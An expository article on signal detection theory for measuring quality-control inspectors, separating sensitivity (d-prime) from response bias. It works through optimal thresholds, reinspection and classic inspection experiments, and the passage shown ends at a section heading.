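# Signal detection theory for measuring inspectors: telling sensitivity apart from response bias

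## Hits, false alarms and the two quantities behind them

Signal detection theory is a framework for analysing any decision that people make on noisy evidence (Wixted, *Signal Detection Theory*, 2026). Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, and researchers now apply it to hearing, memory, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts, baggage screening and the inspection of manufactured goods.

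An inspector accepts or rejects items one at a time, and the difference between a defect and a harmless blemish can be slight. When defects get through, the inspector may be unable to tell defective items from good ones, or may notice that something looks wrong but be reluctant to reject the item. Training or better lighting may correct the inability but will do little for the reluctance, which calls for new instructions or a change in what the inspector stands to gain and lose.

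Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) attribute this decline mostly to inspectors becoming less willing to reject items. Managers who treated it as a loss of ability to spot faults would choose the wrong remedy.

### Four outcomes, two rates

Each item is either defective or good, and the inspector either rejects it or accepts it. That gives four possible outcomes.

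| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective item | Hit | Miss |
| Good item | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The names come from experiments in which a listener reported whether a faint tone was present. In inspection, the "signal" is the defect, so a "yes" is a rejection. Quality engineers call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error. For decisions about an entire lot, they use the terms producer's risk (rejecting a good lot) and consumer's risk (accepting a bad one).

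Two proportions summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of defective items. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of good items. The other two rates follow from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct acceptance is 1 − F. F is easy to confuse with the share of rejected items that are good, but that share has a different denominator and depends on how many defects were in the batch.

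Industry has usually relied on the first of these proportions alone. The percentage of defects detected was the most common index of inspection performance when Embrey wrote the doctoral thesis *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1976). But an inspector can raise this percentage without getting better at telling defective items from good ones. Someone who rejects every item catches 100 percent of the defects. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. If two inspectors each catch 84 percent of the defects, one may still be rejecting twice as many good items as the other.

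Stanislaw and Todorov list other simple scores that also mix ability with willingness to reject: the false-alarm rate, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the overall proportion of correct decisions. The choice of score matters in practice. Embrey cites a 1967 study by Sosnowy in which the ranking of a group of inspectors changed drastically with the measure of efficiency.

### Two curves and a threshold

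Embrey uses coin checking as an example of an inspection task. The inspector looks at a coin, feels its weight and perhaps drops it to hear how it rings. Signal detection theory assumes that these impressions combine into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that the coin is bad. This quantity varies from coin to coin, even among good coins, because no two are exactly alike, the surroundings can obscure a flaw, and random activity in the inspector's nervous system adds further variation.

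Over many coins, the good ones produce a spread of evidence values, and the defective ones produce another spread that is higher on average. In the simplest version of the theory, the equal-variance model, both spreads follow bell-shaped normal curves with the same standard deviation. The two curves overlap, so some good coins look worse than some defective ones.

Because the evidence is ambiguous where the curves overlap, the theory has the inspector use a threshold, rejecting any item whose evidence exceeds it and accepting the rest. H is then the part of the defective curve above the threshold, and F is the part of the good curve above it.

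In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, the good curve is centred at 0 and the defective curve at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. About 93 percent of the defective curve lies above the threshold (the hit rate), as does about 31 percent of the good curve (the false-alarm rate). If the same inspector raises the threshold to 1.5, the false-alarm rate falls to about 7 percent, but the hit rate also falls, to about 69 percent. Moving the threshold always changes both rates in the same direction. To catch more defects and reject fewer good items at once, the inspector has to reduce the overlap between the curves.

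Every pair of rates depends on two quantities. The first is the distance between the curves, which is the inspector's sensitivity, or how well he or she can tell defective items from good ones. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate instead.) The second is the position of the threshold, which determines response bias, the inclination towards accepting or rejecting.

### From the rates to d-prime, c and beta

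The model has only two unknowns, sensitivity and response bias, and the inspection record provides two numbers, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. These are enough to solve for both unknowns, even though nobody can observe the evidence inside an inspector's head.

The calculation uses z-scores. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area is to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. z(0.84) is about 0.99, and z(0.16) is about −0.99. Excel's NORMSINV function converts p to z(p).

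Now put the centre of the good curve at 0, the centre of the defective curve at an unknown distance d′ ("d-prime") to the right, and the threshold at an unknown point t. The share of the good curve above t is F, and because the normal curve is symmetrical this means that z(F) = −t. The share of the defective curve above t is H, which means that z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes t and leaves the measure of sensitivity:

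d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the inspector cannot tell the two kinds of item apart at all. A d′ of 2 means that the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart.

For response bias, the natural reference point is halfway between the curves, at d′/2, where the evidence is equally likely to come from a good item or a defective one. The criterion, c, is the distance from that midpoint to the threshold. Substituting the expressions for t and d′ gives:

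c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A positive c means the inspector is reluctant to reject and requires more evidence than the midpoint to do so, while a negative c means the inspector rejects readily.

The same threshold can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, beta: the height of the defective curve at the threshold divided by the height of the good curve there. If beta is 3, evidence of exactly threshold strength is three times likelier to come from a defective item than from a good one. Writing out the formula for the normal curve at t and taking the natural logarithm of the ratio leaves a very short expression:

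ln(beta) = c × d′

An unbiased inspector has c = 0 and therefore beta = 1. When c is not 0, beta depends on sensitivity as well as on the threshold. If c is 0.5, for example, beta is about 1.6 for an inspector whose d′ is 1 and about 4.5 for one whose d′ is 3. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many authors now prefer c for this reason, although beta was historically more popular.

Published values of c are directly comparable only if they use the same definition. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so a negative value means reluctance to say "yes". Others measure from a different starting point. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 trials without a signal, for a d′ of 1.17. Landy measures c from the centre of the no-signal curve and gets 0.385, which looks like caution. Measuring from the midpoint between the two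 curves gives −0.20, a slight inclination to say "yes".

### Three inspectors

Suppose three inspectors check the same kind of product, and someone who reliably knows which items are defective has scored their decisions.

| Inspector | Hit rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | d′ | c | beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 0.49 | 2.63 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.49 | −0.25 | 0.69 |

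For B, z(0.69) is 0.496 and z(0.07) is −1.476. Their difference is 1.97. Their sum is −0.98, and half of that with the sign reversed is 0.49.

On the usual industrial index, A and C tie at 84 percent and B comes last. The d′ column shows that A and B are equally able to tell good items from bad (the gap of 0.02 comes only from rounding the rates), but B needs more evidence before rejecting an item. C is less able to tell good items from bad, and matches A's hit rate only by rejecting items more readily.

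In a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them defective, A and C would each let 16 defects through, but A would reject 144 good items and C would reject 279. B would let 31 defects through and reject 63 good items. Whether B's result is better or worse than A's depends on what a missed defect costs compared with a wasted good item, which d′ does not measure. But d′ does rule out training B to recognise defects as a response to B's record.

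The overall proportion of correct decisions would also mislead a manager here. In that batch, B is right about 91 percent of the time and A about 84 percent, so B looks like the better inspector. In a batch with equal numbers of good and defective items, B is right 81 percent of the time and A is still right 84 percent of the time. The ranking reverses even though neither inspector's ability or threshold has changed.

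The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these relations on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. An inspector of fixed sensitivity who moves the threshold from very strict to very lax traces a curve from the bottom left corner, where the inspector rejects nothing, to the top right corner, where the inspector rejects everything. A d′ of 0 gives the straight diagonal between those corners, and higher values give curves that bow further towards the top left. A and B are on practically the same curve. If B relaxed the threshold enough to reject 16 percent of good items, B's hit rate would rise to 84 percent, the same as A's. C is on a lower curve and would catch only 69 percent of the defects at that false-alarm rate. The area under the curve also measures sensitivity. It equals the proportion of correct choices the inspector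 would make if shown one good and one defective item together and asked to pick the defective one. That proportion is about 92 percent for A and B, and 85 percent for C.

All of this assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. One pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test this assumption, and when the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail for an inspector who catches every defect or never rejects a good item. The normal curve never reaches zero, so some of its area lies beyond any finite threshold. This makes z(0) minus infinity and z(1) plus infinity, and a single such rate makes d′ infinite. Few inspectors are really perfect, so a rate of exactly 0 or 1 usually means that the sample was too small to contain an error.

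Inspectors will often have an observed hit rate of 1, because defects tend to be rare. If 1 percent of items are defective, 500 decisions will include only about five defective items, and an inspector whose true hit rate is 0.84 will catch all five about 42 percent of the time.

Two corrections for rates of 0 or 1 are in wide use. One adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of defective and good items, before calculating the rates. The other, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe as the most common remedy, changes only the extreme rate, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate that rate. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two by simulating observers whose true d′ was known, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of settings. The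 first correction usually gave the less biased estimate, and it always erred by underestimating d′. The second could overestimate or underestimate d′, sometimes badly. For a very lax observer with a true d′ of 1, tested on 100 trials, it gave an average estimate of 0.56.

Hautus's preferred rule applies to every record, even those without extreme rates. In ordinary cases it changes d′ only slightly, as in Landy's example, where it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

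The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but it cannot add information that the record lacks. Suppose an inspector rejects 40 of 50 defective items and no good ones. The corrected d′ is about 2.5 if there were 10 good items, 3.2 if there were 50, and 3.9 if there were 500. The inspector made no false alarms in any of these cases, and the estimate mostly reflects how many chances there were to make one. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in simulations that the number of trials and the difficulty of the task can distort d′, beyond the distortion from the corrections themselves. A d′ based on a corrected rate is best treated as a rough figure, and two such values from records of very different length are hardly comparable.

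### Where the method came from

Before the 1950s, psychologists who studied the limits of the senses mostly assumed a fixed sensory threshold, below which a person could perceive nothing. This made false alarms hard to explain, because a person should have nothing to report when no stimulus has crossed the threshold. Early experimenters told people who gave false alarms to be more careful. Embrey points out that this encouraged them to say "no" whenever they were unsure. Later researchers treated false alarms as guesses and subtracted a correction for them.

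The alternative came from the problem of detecting signals in noisy channels, particularly radar. Embrey credits two groups that worked independently, at Michigan and Harvard. The Michigan group was the Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers there on ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets, a new assistant professor, helped develop the theory and extended it into a general account of how people detect and discriminate stimuli. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard text.

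Inspection researchers were late to adopt signal detection theory. Leaving aside related work such as sonar detection, Embrey identifies Wallack and Adams (1969) as the first published inspection study to use it. The inspectors in that study checked electrical cables for conductors nicked or scraped during wire stripping. Given the method's advantages, Embrey was surprised that so few other inspection studies had used it by 1976.

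The method eventually entered a formal standard, BS 5701-4, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in October 2003 as the fourth part of its *Guide to quality control and performance improvement using qualitative (attribute) data*. Attribute data record whether items pass or fail. Unlike measurements, which come from calibrated instruments, pass-or-fail decisions often come from what BSI calls "uncalibrated people against subjective criteria". BSI (2003) lists Annex A as covering the application of signal detection theory to the assessment of inspection performance. The annex is normative, which means that it forms part of the standard proper.

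## Where the threshold should sit for a given defect rate and set of costs

Inspectors A and B effectively differed only in where they set the threshold. The better setting depends on how common defects are and what each kind of mistake costs. If both are known, signal detection theory gives a single best threshold for each level of sensitivity.

### From expected value to a threshold

Suppose an item has produced evidence of strength x. The inspector can reject or accept it, and either decision may turn out right or wrong. Let V stand for the value of a right decision and C for the cost of a wrong one, with costs written as positive numbers. P(defect | x) is the probability that the item is defective, given the evidence. On average, the two decisions are worth:

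rejecting: P(defect | x) × V(hit) − P(good | x) × C(false alarm)

accepting: P(good | x) × V(correct acceptance) − P(defect | x) × C(miss)

Rejecting is the better choice when the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms for defective items on one side and those for good items on the other gives:

P(defect | x) / P(good | x) > [V(correct acceptance) + C(false alarm)] / [V(hit) + C(miss)]

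The left side is the odds that this item is defective. The right side is the inspector's gain from judging a good item correctly rather than incorrectly, divided by the corresponding gain for a defective item.

Bayes' rule splits the odds on the left into two parts. They equal the odds before the inspector looked, P(defect)/P(good), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing both sides by the earlier odds leaves the rule for the threshold. The inspector should reject when:

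likelihood ratio > [P(good) / P(defect)] × [V(correct acceptance) + C(false alarm)] / [V(hit) + C(miss)]

The right-hand side of the formula is the best value of beta. Embrey gives the formula in this form. Landy enters costs as negative values, which turns the plus signs into minus signs but gives the same result. Because ln(beta) = c × d′, the best criterion c is ln(beta) / d′, with beta at its best value. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the defect rate and the payoffs shift the criterion by separate amounts that add together.

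Only the sums in the brackets matter, so a £1 bonus for each defect caught has the same effect on the best threshold as a £1 fine for each defect missed.

### What the inspector has to know and want

The rule is right for an inspector who knows the defect rate and the payoffs and wants the highest average payoff, but in a factory each of these conditions can fail. Embrey stresses that the relevant probabilities are the inspector's own estimates, which depend heavily on feedback. An inspector who knows that a batch came from a "rogue machine" will be more ready to reject borderline items. If inspectors never learn how many defects a batch contained, they have little basis for estimating the defect rate.

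Inspectors also face personal payoffs. Embrey describes an inspector who checks a colleague's work and knows that too many rejections could get the colleague dismissed. This inspector has a reason, absent from the firm's accounts, to accept borderline items. The inspector's threshold for rejecting items may be too strict for the firm and still be the best one for the payoffs the inspector faces.

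Expected value is a sensible guide for inspection, which is highly repetitive. Some people object to using it for one-off gambles, but Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argue in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that any strategy is by nature something a person applies repeatedly. An inspector might have a different aim, such as keeping the number of defects leaving the factory constant, and would then need a different threshold. Even the best-fitting of the five models tested in *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998) needed an adjustment because people move the threshold too little.

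### How far the hit rate should fall

In this example, an inspector has a d′ of 2, a miss costs as much as a false alarm, and the two kinds of correct decision are worth the same. The payoff part of the formula is then 1, so the best beta is the number of good items per defective item.

| Defect rate | Best beta | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 15.9% |
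| 20% | 4 | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

For the 10 percent row, c is the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.197, divided by 2, or 1.10. The threshold is 2.10 standard deviations above the centre of the good curve and 0.10 above the centre of the defective curve, so slightly under half of the defective items exceed it.

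The inspector's d′ is 2 in every row. The percentage of defects caught falls from 84 to 46 as defects become rarer because the best threshold moves, though a manager who watched only that percentage would probably conclude that the inspector had become careless. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 defects, the inspector at the best threshold misses 54 defects and rejects 16 good items, a total of 70 mistakes. Leaving the threshold at the midpoint, like inspector A's, would produce 159 mistakes, most of them false alarms.

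In the bottom row, where ten of 1,000 items are defective, the best threshold catches about one defect. It leads to about 9.5 mistakes, compared with 10 if the firm accepted everything without inspection. If misses and false alarms really cost the same, an inspector with a d′ of 2 is hardly worth employing at that defect rate.

Sensitivity makes a large difference to the hit rate when defects are rare. A less sensitive inspector's curves overlap more, and the optimal criterion is also more extreme because the formula divides by d′. At a defect rate of 10 percent and equal costs, the hit rate at the optimal criterion is about 4 percent for a d′ of 1 and 78 percent for a d′ of 3.

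Misses and false alarms often have unequal costs. Landy points out that for an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can mean a bomb on a plane. The rarity of bombs favors a strict threshold, but the costs favor a lax one. In manufacturing, the costs can favor either. Embrey says an inspector should scrap an article that has been through extremely expensive processing only when certain it is defective, but should reject a cheap article intended for very discriminating customers at the slightest doubt.

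If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the payoff part of the formula becomes 1/9. At a defect rate of 10 percent, this cancels the 9 that comes from the scarcity of defects, so the best c returns to 0 and the hit rate to 84 percent. The inspector's sensitivity has not changed, so catching more defects also means false alarms on 15.9 percent of good items. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the mistakes in the batch with 100 defects now cost 286 units, compared with 502 if the inspector kept the threshold that suited equal costs. At a defect rate of 1 percent, a miss has to cost 99 times as much as a false alarm to bring the best c back to 0.

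A hit rate of 46 percent can therefore be optimal under the stated payoffs and still be bad for the firm. If missed defects cost the firm nine times as much as false alarms, but supervisors complain equally about both, the inspector has set a threshold that suits the supervisors' complaints rather than the firm's costs.

### Why a misplaced threshold costs so little

When the evidence for an item falls exactly on the best threshold, rejecting and accepting it have the same expected value. If the inspector sets the threshold slightly too high, this changes only the decisions on items just above the best threshold, for which the two choices have nearly the same expected value. The loss is therefore very small at first, then grows roughly with the square of the error as the inspector starts to get clearer cases wrong.

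With a d′ of 2, equal costs and defects in half the items, the best threshold gives 84.1 percent correct decisions. A threshold half a standard deviation away gives 81.2 percent, and one a full standard deviation away gives 73.9 percent. If the inspector earns a fixed sum for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one, these misplaced thresholds reduce earnings by 3 and 12 percent. Winterfeldt and Edwards put the loss from misplacing the threshold by a full standard deviation at about 10 percent or less. They call costs and payoffs "rather feeble" as instructions, because people lose so little by disregarding them.

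These percentages make the careless inspector look somewhat better than they should, because a coin toss would get 50 percent correct. Good inspection adds 34 percentage points to that, and an error of a full standard deviation loses 10 of them, or 30 percent of the gain. Winterfeldt and Edwards recognise this problem and suggest measuring losses against the range between the best strategy and one that ignores the item.

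When defects are rare, accuracy falls even less as the threshold rises above the optimum. At a defect rate of 10 percent with equal costs, accepting everything gives 90 percent correct decisions, and the best threshold gives only 93 percent. An inspector who sets the threshold far too high, and so rejects too few items, therefore loses at most 3 percentage points. An inspector who moves c only halfway from 0 to the optimum of 1.10 is still right 91.3 percent of the time and catches 67 percent of the defects, compared with 46 percent at the optimum. Two inspectors with very different hit rates can therefore earn almost the same, and experience of the payoffs gives them little help in finding the better threshold.

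The threshold's position affects the expected payoff most when sensitivity is moderate. No threshold achieves much when d′ is very low, and the exact position hardly matters when d′ is very high because few items lie near any sensible threshold. Winterfeldt and Edwards recommend a d′ between 2 and 3, and higher stakes, for experimenters who want payoffs to strongly influence behaviour. Doubling every payoff doubles the money lost through a bad threshold, although the percentage lost stays the same.

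In 1973 Winterfeldt and Edwards could not cite experiments that tested whether the flatness of the payoff curve around its peak affects behaviour. Bohil and Maddox later tested this in *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization* by varying how easily people could tell two categories apart, how common each category was and what the answers paid. People came closer to the best performance when the curve was steeper around its peak.

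Because the payoff changes little near the best threshold, inspectors also have little reason to hold their threshold steady from one item to the next. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that varying the threshold enough to lower the measured d′ from 2.0 to 1.4 reduces the payoff by less than 10 percent. The inspector would barely notice the loss, but anyone analysing the record would underestimate how well that inspector can see defects.

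### Two inspectors in series

Manufacturers of critical parts often inspect them more than once. When inspectors work in series, the second checks only the items the first accepted. The first has already removed many defects, so the second faces a lower defect rate and should use a stricter threshold, requiring stronger evidence before rejecting an item.

Suppose that two inspectors check items in sequence, each with a d′ of 2, that a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, and that 100 of 1,000 items are defective. The first inspector works at a c of 0, rejects 84 defective items and 143 good ones, and passes the other 773 to the second. Only 16 of these, or 2.1 percent, are defective. At the same costs, the second inspector's best c is 0.83, which gives a hit rate of 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for the first. The two are equally able, and both have chosen the right threshold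 for their items. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) calls this decline over successive stages the fault rate effect and treats it as a limit on what reinspection can achieve.

A manager could bring the second inspector's hit rate back to 84 percent by making a miss count as much as 48 false alarms. The second inspector would then catch 13 of the remaining 16 defects instead of 9, but would reject 120 more good items instead of 25. Since a miss actually costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the 120 false alarms would cancel the entire saving from the 13 catches, and the firm would do no better than with one inspector.

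Changing the first inspector's payoffs works better. A defect that gets past the first inspector still has to get past the second, so on average the first inspector's misses cost less than 9 units each. If the inspectors judge independently, the best arrangement is for the first to treat a miss as about 3 times as bad as a false alarm and for the second to keep treating it as 9 times as bad. Both then use a c of about 0.54, and each has a hit rate of 68 percent. Together they catch 90 percent of the defects and reject 12 percent of the good items, which is better on both counts than one inspector working alone. The total cost of mistakes is 286 units with one inspector, 230 with two who both work to the 9-to-1 ratio, and 202 with separate payoffs.

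*The Two-Inspector Problem* used an optimisation program to select the best payoff matrix for each inspector, then compared different ways of combining the two inspectors. As expected, two inspectors did better than one, and better inspectors gave better results. The method of combining them changed the whole system's performance by only 5 to 10 percent. The model also treats inspectors as "conservative", which in this literature usually means that they adjust the threshold less than they should. The degree of conservatism mattered even less, which is not very surprising with such a flat optimum. The best inspection strategy remained best when the quality of incoming items changed, provided that each inspector had the right payoff matrix. The model shows what firms could gain from separate payoffs if inspectors responded to them, but it does not establish that they would.

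*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) applies the same kind of model to teams of a person and a machine.

Independence is a demanding assumption here, because it means that the defective items the first inspector misses are no harder for the second inspector than other defective items, and that the same holds for false alarms on good items. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney review the mathematics of detectors in series and in parallel, and report that a likelihood-ratio threshold is the best rule for each detector when their observations are independent in this sense. But a hairline crack that one person overlooks may be hard for anybody to see. The second inspector would then have a lower d′ on the remaining items as well as a lower defect rate, and would add less than the calculation above suggests.

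The breast screening study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second reader adds, although its second reader saw all the images, not just those the first had passed. Two radiologists independently read the mammograms of 99,013 women. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false alarms. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. Leaving aside the second reader's time, the extra reading is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

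### Allowing for inspectors who adjust

Calculations for repeated inspection often give an inspector the same error rates at every stage. Duffuaa and Khan (2005), in *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures*, provide equations for how the mix of items changes as parts for aircraft or gas ignition systems go through several cycles of inspection. Their model sorts items into good, rework and scrap. With only good and defective items, each cycle multiplies the number of remaining defects by the miss rate and the number of good items by the rate of correct acceptance. If the hit rate stays at 84 percent and the false-alarm rate at 16 percent, a defect rate of 10 percent falls to 2.1 percent after one cycle and to 0.4 percent after two. Duffuaa and Khan acknowledge that real error rates are not fixed, and mention fatigue, the working environment and the time allowed. Signal detection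 theory gives another reason for error rates to change, because an inspector who follows the threshold formula will miss a larger share of the defects as they become rarer.

*Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (Sylla and Drury, 1995) builds this adjustment into a model of acceptance sampling, in which a firm accepts or rejects each lot according to the number of defective items in a sample from it. The model gives each inspector a "lability" between 0 and 1. An inspector at 0 has the same error rates whatever the quality of the lot, while one at 1 responds fully to the defect rate and the payoffs, as signal detection theory prescribes. Real inspectors may lie anywhere in between.

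Where an inspector sets the threshold can change whether a lot is accepted. Take two inspectors with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for the two kinds of mistake. The first keeps the threshold at the midpoint, and the second adjusts it to the best position for the defect rate. If 1 percent of the items in a lot are defective, the first rejects about 17 percent of them, which makes the lot look much worse than it is. The second rejects about 0.15 percent, which makes it look better than it is. At a defect rate of 10 percent, the first rejects about 23 percent of the items and the second about 6 percent. A firm that knows which kind of inspector it has can estimate a lot's quality from the rejection rate, and can set the sample size and the permitted number of defects accordingly.

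Sylla and Drury conclude that an imperfect inspector can compensate for potential errors by adjusting the threshold in the direction the theory specifies, even if the adjustment is conservative. In their abstract, they describe that direction as more misses and fewer false alarms when defects become more common, which is probably a slip, since the formula implies the reverse for fixed payoffs. They illustrate the model with a numerical example. To use the model, a firm would first have to measure its inspectors' lability by recording their hit and false-alarm rates at more than one known defect rate.

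## Experiments that changed the defect rate or the payoffs

The threshold formula predicts that the hit and false-alarm rates will both fall as defects become rarer, while d′ stays the same. To check whether inspectors follow the formula, an experimenter has to control the defect rate or the payoffs and record rejections of both good and defective items. Embrey found in 1976 that rather few inspection studies had deliberately varied the defect rate, and the best-known early ones reported only how many defects the inspectors caught.

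### Fewer catches when defects are rare

In 1968 Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task, with a different defect rate for each group, and measured the share of defective items they caught. Groups with lower defect rates caught a smaller share, and Harris concluded that accuracy declines with the defect rate. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the data in 1975 using the equal-variance model. They found no significant difference in d′ between the four groups and said Harris was wrong.

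Part of this dispute is about the word "accuracy". Harris's inspectors did miss a larger share of the defects when defects were rare. Baker and Schuck were concerned with why. If d′ really stayed the same, the inspectors must have become more reluctant to reject. Their evidence for this is only moderate. The four groups consisted of different people, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups were equally sensitive. Baker and Schuck also had to assume equal variance without testing it.

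Laboratory studies of watch-keeping, in which people monitor a display for occasional signals, add some support. Baddeley and Colquhoun reported in 1969 that when a larger share of events were signals, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rose. A moving threshold produces this pattern, but sensitivity could also have changed. For example, if an inspector's hit rate falls from 84 to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate from 16 to 10 percent, c rises from 0 to 0.51, but d′ also drops from 2.0 to 1.5.

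In a 1969 experiment by Fox and Haslegrave in an industrial setting, inspectors checked screws for various faults, with the screws either stationary or moving on a conveyor at 52 feet a minute. The share of defects caught rose linearly with the defect rate when the screws were stationary, but did not change significantly when they were on the conveyor.

Embrey suspected that the conveyor's speed had overwhelmed the effect. This is plausible if inspectors search an item for a flaw before judging it, as Drury proposed in 1973 after comparing several studies of inspection speed. Inspectors can't apply a threshold to a flaw they haven't seen, so on a fast belt the threshold has less influence on how many defects they catch.

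By 1978, many studies had found that both kinds of inspector error changed systematically with incoming quality, according to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*. To find out how much of this change comes from the inspector's threshold, an experimenter has to compare that threshold with the best one at several known defect rates.

### Cables at four defect rates

Wallack and Adams made this comparison in their 1969 study of stripped electrical cables. Seven inspectors examined lots of 260 cables, of which 5, 15, 25 or 35 percent were defective. Inspectors gained one unit for each correct decision and lost three for each error of either kind. Because the payoffs were symmetrical, the best beta depended only on the defect rate.

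| Defect rate | Defective cables in the lot | Best beta |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 19 |
| 15% | 39 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 65 | 3 |
| 35% | 91 | 1.9 |

The inspectors' average betas generally differed from the best values and did not follow the same order. The difference was greatest at the lowest defect rate. Wallack and Adams suggested that the inspectors had not used the payoffs, or that they belonged to two subgroups with different degrees of bias. The payoffs were easy to ignore because they were in abstract units that brought no reward.

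Embrey reviewed the study and thought the comparison with the best betas was misplaced. Wallack and Adams had not checked whether the theory fitted their inspectors, although they had published the hit and false-alarm rates needed to do so. Embrey converted these rates to z-scores and plotted them. The theory predicts a straight line, but only two of the seven inspectors produced one, and the slope did not support equal variances. The inspectors had also trained on samples with 80, 60, 35 and 15 percent defects, so they had never practised at 5 or 25 percent.

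Embrey also objected to an approximation that Wallack and Adams had used without saying so. It let them include values of d′ in their table of results even for inspectors who had made no false alarms or caught every defect. According to Embrey, the approximation inflated these values, which then went into the group averages.

Suppose an inspector checking the lot with 5 percent defects catches 10 of the 13 defective cables and rejects none of the 247 good ones. If the analyst replaces the false-alarm rate of 0 with 1/(2 × 247), beta is about 47. If the inspector had rejected one good cable, beta would be 25, and if two, 14. A difference of two cables out of 260 thus moves the estimate from far above the best value of 19 to below it, so it is not surprising that the results looked worst at this defect rate.

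Embrey concluded only that the unequal-variance model could describe some of the inspectors, and that the inspectors did not appear to change their thresholds when the defect rate changed. The second conclusion needs caution because the lots were too small to measure beta well and the inspectors had little reason to adjust it.

### Three practised students

Embrey's own experiments used a much simpler task, which gave up realism for better measurement. A projector showed nine black discs on a screen in a darkened room. On each trial a shutter opened for a quarter of a second, and on some trials a second projector added a faint light, the "defect", to the central disc. The task therefore involved no search. Embrey adjusted the brightness so that each person could only just detect the light.

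Three final-year undergraduates took part, each after at least 2,000 practice trials. They pressed one of six buttons, from "definitely non-signal" to "definitely signal". These ratings gave several thresholds from one session, so Embrey could fit an ROC curve instead of relying on a single pair of rates. A correct answer earned one, two or three points depending on the student's confidence, and a wrong answer lost the same number. As in the cable study, the best beta therefore depended only on the defect rate.

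In experiment 4, the light appeared on 50 percent of trials in some sessions and on 10 percent in others. Each condition had 500 trials, with a rest after every 100. In the feedback sessions, the students could read a printout of their hits, misses, false alarms, correct rejections and points during each rest. Before each session, Embrey told them either that the rate would be the same as in practice, which was 50 percent, or only that it would be "low".

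None of the five sensitivity indices changed significantly with the defect rate or with feedback. The thresholds did change, as the natural logarithm of beta shows. (The base of the logarithm matters for comparison with the best values. The curve-fitting program in the thesis's appendix uses FORTRAN's ALOG function, which gives natural logarithms.)

| | Best ln(beta) | Mean with feedback | Mean without feedback |
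|---|---|---|---|
| 50% defects | 0 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10% defects | 2.20 | 1.35 | 0.87 |
| Change | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

The students made about 55 percent of the ideal change with feedback and about 21 percent without it. The difference between the two defect rates was statistically significant only with feedback. Embrey's explanation was that the students knew the rate had fallen, but only the printout showed them by how much.

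Response times partly support the idea that the threshold moved. With a stricter threshold, most good items lie further below it and should be easier to accept, and the students did accept them faster when only 10 percent of trials contained the light. False alarms should have become slower, but they also became faster. Embrey attributed this to habit, since the students were answering quickly on most trials and probably kept the same pace on the rest.

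With only three people, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in sensitivity, and a block of 100 trials at the lower rate contained only ten signals. The order of sessions was only partly random, because all three students did the 50 percent session with feedback first, as a warm-up. Log beta also rose during sessions, even though the defect rate was constant and the students rested often. Embrey guessed that they suspected a change was coming.

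The reward scheme was also weak at the 10 percent rate. Each student received 50p per session and 25p more for scoring at least 750 points. A student who pressed "definitely non-signal" on every trial would have scored 1,200. According to Embrey, most of the students knew that they could score highly by giving this answer on most trials. The bonus therefore gave them no reason to look for the best threshold, and some of the apparent adjustment may have been a shift towards the easy answer.

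### A change during the session

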